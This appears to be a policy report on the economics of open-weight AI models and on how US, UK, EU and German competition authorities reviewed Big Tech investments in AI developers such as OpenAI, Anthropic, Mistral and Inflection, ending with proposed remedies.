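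Developers who release a model often keep the training data and much of the training software to themselves, so outsiders can study the finished model but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. Users may also have to supply their own safeguards. Anthropic argues that many such models lack safeguards that match their abilities, particularly in biology and cybersecurity.

A company that uses free weights still has to pay for computing power. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, which is too much for any single accelerator but fits in the memory of a server with eight Blackwell chips. Renting this server costs about $286,000 a year at the April price of $4.08 per chip per hour. The same money would buy about 2.2 trillion tokens from companies that host open models, at an average price of $0.13 per million tokens.

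Few users need that many, so most people who choose an open model will pay someone else to run it. Many companies can offer the same model, so users can change hosts easily, and the competition keeps prices low. But the hosts need GPUs too. They include the startups that were struggling to find capacity in November. SemiAnalysis names strong demand for open-weight models as one reason Blackwell chips were so scarce. A general chip shortage can therefore still affect people who use open models, even though open weights protect them against one developer's decisions.

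A company that gives away its models' weights collects nothing from users who run them elsewhere, so it needs another reason to pay for training. Alibaba, which develops open models and backs Moonshot, also sells cloud computing. Nvidia sells the chips that its open Nemotron models run on. Both can profit when more people use AI, whichever company hosts it. Smaller developers depend on investors and on selling access to their own hosted versions. Open models therefore also have large backers, which are in some of the same businesses as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

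According to Anthropic, some developers also train their models on the answers of closed ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large, covert campaigns to collect Claude's answers for this purpose, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. The company says overseas laboratories have used this method extensively to keep pace with American ones, and it names Zhipu, a Chinese developer. It also reports early evidence that its new defenses have cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99 percent.

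Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in presenting their progress as copied, but it can also see how its own accounts are used, which outsiders can't. If it is right about the copying and the defenses, open-weight models should fall further behind over the next year, and the companies and researchers who rely on them would have a weaker alternative to the leading developers' models.

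Chinese developers are also short of chips, so a wider gap would not by itself prove Anthropic right. The Wall Street Journal reports that they have been trying to rent Nvidia's latest Rubin chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where richer American competitors are first in line. Zhipu and Alibaba have themselves warned that the American lead is growing. Nobody can take back the weights these companies have already released, but users who want a better model next year will depend on whether the companies can get the computing power to train one and still choose to release its weights.

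## What competition authorities have found and decided

No competition authority has blocked Microsoft's investments in OpenAI or Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In most cases the authorities never decided whether an investment harmed competition, because they first had to decide whether it counted as a merger.

### Why merger law fits these deals badly

Legislators wrote merger law mainly for takeovers. Before an authority can examine a deal's effects, it usually has to show that one company has gained control of another, or at least some influence over it. A backer's influence over an AI developer rarely comes from a single purchase. The backer may hold non-voting shares, supply computing, sell the developer's models and license its technology, and each arrangement can look ordinary by itself. The influence may also grow over several years, with no date on which control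 clearly changes hands.

According to the law firm Willkie, many competition authorities can act only when an investor gains "decisive influence" over a company, whereas the UK requires only "material influence". In the UK, a stake of 25 percent or more generally qualifies, and a smaller one may qualify if the investor also has, for example, a board seat.

In the US, the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy any part of another's shares if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer does not gain control. But investors generally have to notify the US authorities only when they buy voting shares, so a large non-voting stake may never appear in a filing.

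An authority can also challenge a contract, such as an exclusive supply agreement, without treating it as a merger. It then has to show how the contract harms competition, which is difficult in a market where the leading developer changes every year or two.

### The United States

The FTC staff study of January 2025 made no finding that anyone had broken the law. The staff named three areas to watch, which the FTC listed when it published the study:

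- Other developers' access to computing and skilled engineers
- The cost to a developer of changing cloud providers or using several
- Cloud providers' access to sensitive information that their competitors may not have

Ferguson dissented from the chapter on these areas, which he and his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak considered speculation. He pointed out that the staff themselves had called an analysis of the effects on competition "beyond the scope of this report", and he warned that early regulation could stifle AI or drive it abroad. But he thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the largest technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure they did not protect themselves by controlling AI startups.

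In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) wrote that the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI. She valued its detail on the contracts and suggested that future work might look for terms that restrict users' speech.

The two commissioners were right that documents from five companies could not show how the partnerships affected the whole market. That is a good reason to collect more evidence, such as the prices and waiting times cloud providers offer their partners' rivals. But the staff presented the possible harms as questions, so the limited evidence is a weaker reason to leave them out of the study.

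Ferguson became the FTC's chairman later that month. The agency's main public inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 concerns possible harm to consumers, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Neither article describes an inquiry into the backers' stakes.

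AI companies asked the US Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow AI development together. FTC Chair Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both safety rules and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Whatever its benefits for safety, such an agreement could restrict competition between developers much more directly than a backer's minority stake.

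Two other US inquiries relate more closely to the backers' dealings with startups. The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's hire-and-license deal with Groq. In November 2024, news organizations reported that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft that covered cloud computing, software licensing and AI. Nearly two years later, US technology leaders were still asking regulators to act. In a survey described in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026), they said they chose Azure mainly to avoid extra fees.

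In October 2026, Lina Khan, the FTC's former chair, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). A month later, in comments to Axios, she criticized the backers' investments. Under her leadership, the FTC had studied those investments but had not brought a case.

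### The British test

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five AI deals between 2023 and 2025 and published its reasons for each decision. It can review a deal as a merger only if three conditions hold:

1. One business gains control of another, or moves to a higher level of control.
2. The target's UK sales exceed a threshold (£70 million in the 2024 cases), or the two businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share.
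3. The CMA acts in time, usually within four months of the deal's completion or of the main facts becoming public.

British law recognizes three levels of control, and the law firm Macfarlanes explains that moving from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

| Level | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing some proposals |
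| De facto control | Determine that policy without a legal majority |
| Controlling interest | Outvote the other shareholders |

An investor can have material influence without owning many shares. The CMA looks at votes, board seats, supply contracts and loans. A lender might have material influence, for example, if it could threaten to withdraw a loan whenever the company chose a policy the lender disliked.

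None of the five deals went on to the CMA's longer, second stage of investigation.

| Deal | Decision | Did it count as a merger? | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Sales and market share too small |
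| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | No move to de facto control |

### Microsoft and Mistral

Microsoft bought €15 million of Mistral's convertible bonds in 2024. The bonds would give Microsoft less than 1 percent of Mistral, with no board seat or special veto. Mistral also agreed to buy computing from Azure and to offer its leading models there.

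In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA focused on the two companies' contracts because Microsoft's stake in Mistral was too small to matter. It asked whether either contract made Mistral so dependent on Microsoft that Microsoft could influence its commercial policy. An exclusive contract could do this, as could one that restricted how Mistral sold its technology. But Azure supplied only a modest part of the computing Mistral had contracted for, and Mistral could also sell its models through Amazon and others.

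This was an easy case, but the test worried other technology companies. *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* (Hirst, 2024) called the test so vague and broad that it could cast suspicion on almost any investment. The complaint is fair, because the CMA did not say how much computing a developer could buy from one supplier before becoming dependent. A fixed limit would be clearer but easier to avoid. If the limit were half of a developer's computing, a backer could supply 49 percent and still have a lot of influence when other suppliers had no spare capacity.

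### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft's hire-and-license deal with Inflection was the only one of the five that the CMA treated as a merger. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, a business can "cease to be distinct" even if the company that owned it survives, if the buyer gets enough of the business to continue its activities. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and licensed its technology, so the team could carry on with its plans for consumer AI at Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without a license.

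Microsoft's deal with Inflection also met the 25 percent test. The CMA measured shares of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added between 0 and 5 percentage points to Microsoft's share.

Whether the CMA can review a deal under this test depends heavily on the buyer's existing share. Suppose, for illustration, Inflection had 1 percent of visits. If the buyer had 60 percent, its share would rise to 61 percent and the CMA could review the deal. If the buyer had 5 percent, its share would rise to 6 percent and the CMA could not review the deal under this test, even though the same independent chatbot would disappear. Microsoft's earlier investment in OpenAI therefore probably helped bring its deal with Inflection under review.

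The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits and had failed to increase or keep its users. Competitors could easily copy Pi's main distinction, a focus on emotional intelligence. Potential business customers who had considered Inflection's models named no feature that made the models more attractive than established alternatives.

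The CMA's decision makes it harder for companies to avoid British merger review by hiring a startup's team instead of buying the startup. It offers less protection to startups that are running out of money, because a struggling company will usually look like a weak competitor. The decision also came more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring, so if the CMA had found serious harm, it would have had to rebuild a company whose staff had already left.

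### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million in its last financial year, and the CMA did not find any product or service for which the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent. It therefore had no power to review the investment and did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon had consistently denied.

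Anthropic would almost certainly pass a £70 million sales test today. At the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024, £70 million is about $88 million, less than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The CMA could not use Anthropic's growth to reopen the 2023 investment, but it would have a better chance of reviewing a new deal that gave Amazon more influence.

In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, but it had a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA noted that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and that their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Internal documents showed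 frequent contact with Google, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

The Google decision is better evidence about Google's influence than the Amazon decision is about Amazon's, because the CMA read what the companies' staff wrote to one another. But it describes the partnership in 2024, before Anthropic promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. Anthropic still has several suppliers, which would count against a finding of influence, but a new review would have to consider a much larger contract.

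In April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon, the CMA first learned by accident of the consultation rights in Google's arrangement with Anthropic. Google and Anthropic had signed the first version of a side letter containing these rights in October 2022.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, soon after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, so the CMA had to decide only whether that influence had since increased to de facto control. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (CMA, 2025) examines three areas for evidence of such control.

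The CMA first considered investment and governance. Contracts from 2019 and 2021 gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but Microsoft never used it, and the 2023 contract left it out. The CMA saw cases in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest investor to exert "considerable influence". But in October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

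The CMA considered Microsoft influential in the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI but did not think it drove events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also gave much of the credit to OpenAI's executives and staff. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, but they were not decisive.

Microsoft had stronger influence over OpenAI through its supply of computing power. Company documents suggested that controlling this supply let Microsoft exert significant pressure on OpenAI. The companies relaxed Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing power in January 2025, six weeks before the decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and the CMA gave this change particular weight.

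Microsoft also had rights over how OpenAI could sell its technology. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. The CMA redacted most of what Microsoft said or did in both cases, so outsiders cannot judge how close Microsoft came to a veto.

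During the investigation, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. But in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. OpenAI was then preparing to restructure and had an interest in reducing Microsoft's influence, so its later account was not neutral either. The CMA checked both accounts against internal documents and concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's policy.

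OpenAI had meanwhile become too important to ignore, but the CMA had lost the chance to review Microsoft's original investment.

| Year | What happened | Why the CMA did not review it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft gained material influence | OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and AI was at an early stage |
| 2023 | Microsoft invested another $10 billion | Its level of influence had probably not changed |
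| 2025 | The CMA finished its investigation | It found no new level of control, and the time limit for 2019 had passed |

Each decision was reasonable under the law, but together they meant that the CMA never ruled on how the best-known AI partnership affected competition. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

Some critics argued that government pressure on regulators to support economic growth may have influenced the CMA's decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. That is possible, since the CMA wrote that no "bright line" separates influence from control, but the evidence it published also supports its conclusion. Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their contract twice since then, so a finding of control would be harder to defend today.

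### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission uses the higher standard of decisive influence. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 Commission officials saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it fell short of a takeover.

The Commission regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway, but withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

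Germany's Federal Cartel Office, like the CMA, can review some stakes that fall short of control. It decided in November 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence over it in 2019. A year later it concluded that the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but that Inflection had too little business in Germany for the office to review it.

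British and German rules both covered deals that gave a backer influence over a developer without control, but a deal could still fall outside them if the developer had almost no local sales. A backer gains the most influence when a developer is young and short of money, which is also when the developer is least likely to have many local sales.

### British action in 2026

In a consultation in early 2026, the British government proposed a closed list of factors that could show material influence, to make the CMA's tests more predictable. The factors include the size of a stake, board seats, vetoes, access to confidential information and commercial arrangements, according to VinciWorks' *UK Government outlines proposed changes to competition and markets regime*. The CMA could still consider the computing contracts and information rights that matter in AI partnerships. VinciWorks, a compliance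 training provider, warns companies that the list remains broad.

The CMA has also investigated the cloud market and found that fees for moving data out made it harder for customers to switch. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for important software than its own Azure customers paid. The panel in charge could have imposed remedies but instead recommended that the CMA use its newer powers over digital markets, which allow it to give a company "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct.

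On March 31, 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary, non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on data transfer fees and on making their services work with others, according to Tech Policy Press. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, which it opened in May. On October 16 it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in that field, and said that both cloud companies could do more to improve customer choice. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) also records a November request for evidence on the software that manages users' access and on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, both of which may affect switching.

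These steps matter more to ordinary cloud customers than to frontier developers. Moving data is a tiny part of Anthropic's costs, and the commitments do not change its computing contracts or Amazon's stake. Rules for Microsoft's software could affect developers more. Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Office and Windows, so the rules might make it easier for OpenAI, Anthropic and others to sell competing assistants to the same customers. The CMA has only proposed the designation so far.

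### Proposed remedies

Critics of the partnerships have suggested several ways to limit the backers' power. Each has its own problems, and Ferguson's warning about early regulation applies to all of them, because a rule that suits 2026 contracts may be out of date by 2028.

If companies had to notify authorities of minority deals, authorities would learn of an investment before the time limit for reviewing it expires. The rule could cover any large investment by a company that also supplies the developer with computing, even if the shares carry no votes. Under such a rule, the CMA would not have waited 18 months to learn of Google's side letter with Anthropic. The main objection is that it could delay funding. Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion, and a 30-day waiting period would have left it with 12 days. Authorities could avoid the delay by requiring notice without a waiting period,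 but they would then sometimes have to undo a completed deal.

Limits on exclusivity would let startups buy computing elsewhere and sell through other clouds. But a backer may refuse to build data centers for an unproven startup without assurance that the startup will use them. Putting a time limit on exclusivity would partly address this, because the backer needs the assurance most in the first few years. The limits would also have to cover large minimum purchase commitments, which can have nearly the same effect as exclusivity. EU competition rules already treat a requirement to buy more than 80 percent of a company's needs from a single supplier much like a ban on buying from others. Such requirements lose their automatic legal protection if they last more than five years.

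Authorities could also require information barriers inside a backer, so that staff who see a developer's prices, customers or designs could not work on the backer's competing model. This would be fairly practical for commercial information, since a company can restrict access to its billing records and log who opens them. It would be much less practical for engineers who design chips with the developer, because their work depends on sharing technical details. With a strict barrier, both companies might lose some of the benefits of working together.

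A duty to supply computing on fair terms would stop a cloud provider from favoring its own models or its partner's. An authority would have to decide what is fair, which is hardest in a shortage. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, its own researchers want 60,000 and its customers want 90,000. If everyone gets the same share of what they ask for, the researchers receive 40,000 and the customers 60,000. But if the customers exaggerate and ask for 140,000, they receive 70,000 and the researchers only 30,000, so the authority would have to check what each company needed. The duty could also make providers less willing to build data centers, because they would have to share the new capacity with competitors even when they had paid for it to train their own models.

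The most drastic remedy is to bar companies from owning both a cloud business and a model developer. Google would have to split its cloud business from Google DeepMind, and the cloud business would then have no models of its own to favor. But Google designs its chips and models together, and a split could make both more expensive. DeepMind would also need to buy enormous amounts of computing from another company, much as Anthropic does.

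A milder version would only forbid cloud providers from owning shares in developers. This would remove an important source of money for new developers, while established developers would keep the supply and marketplace contracts they depend on most.
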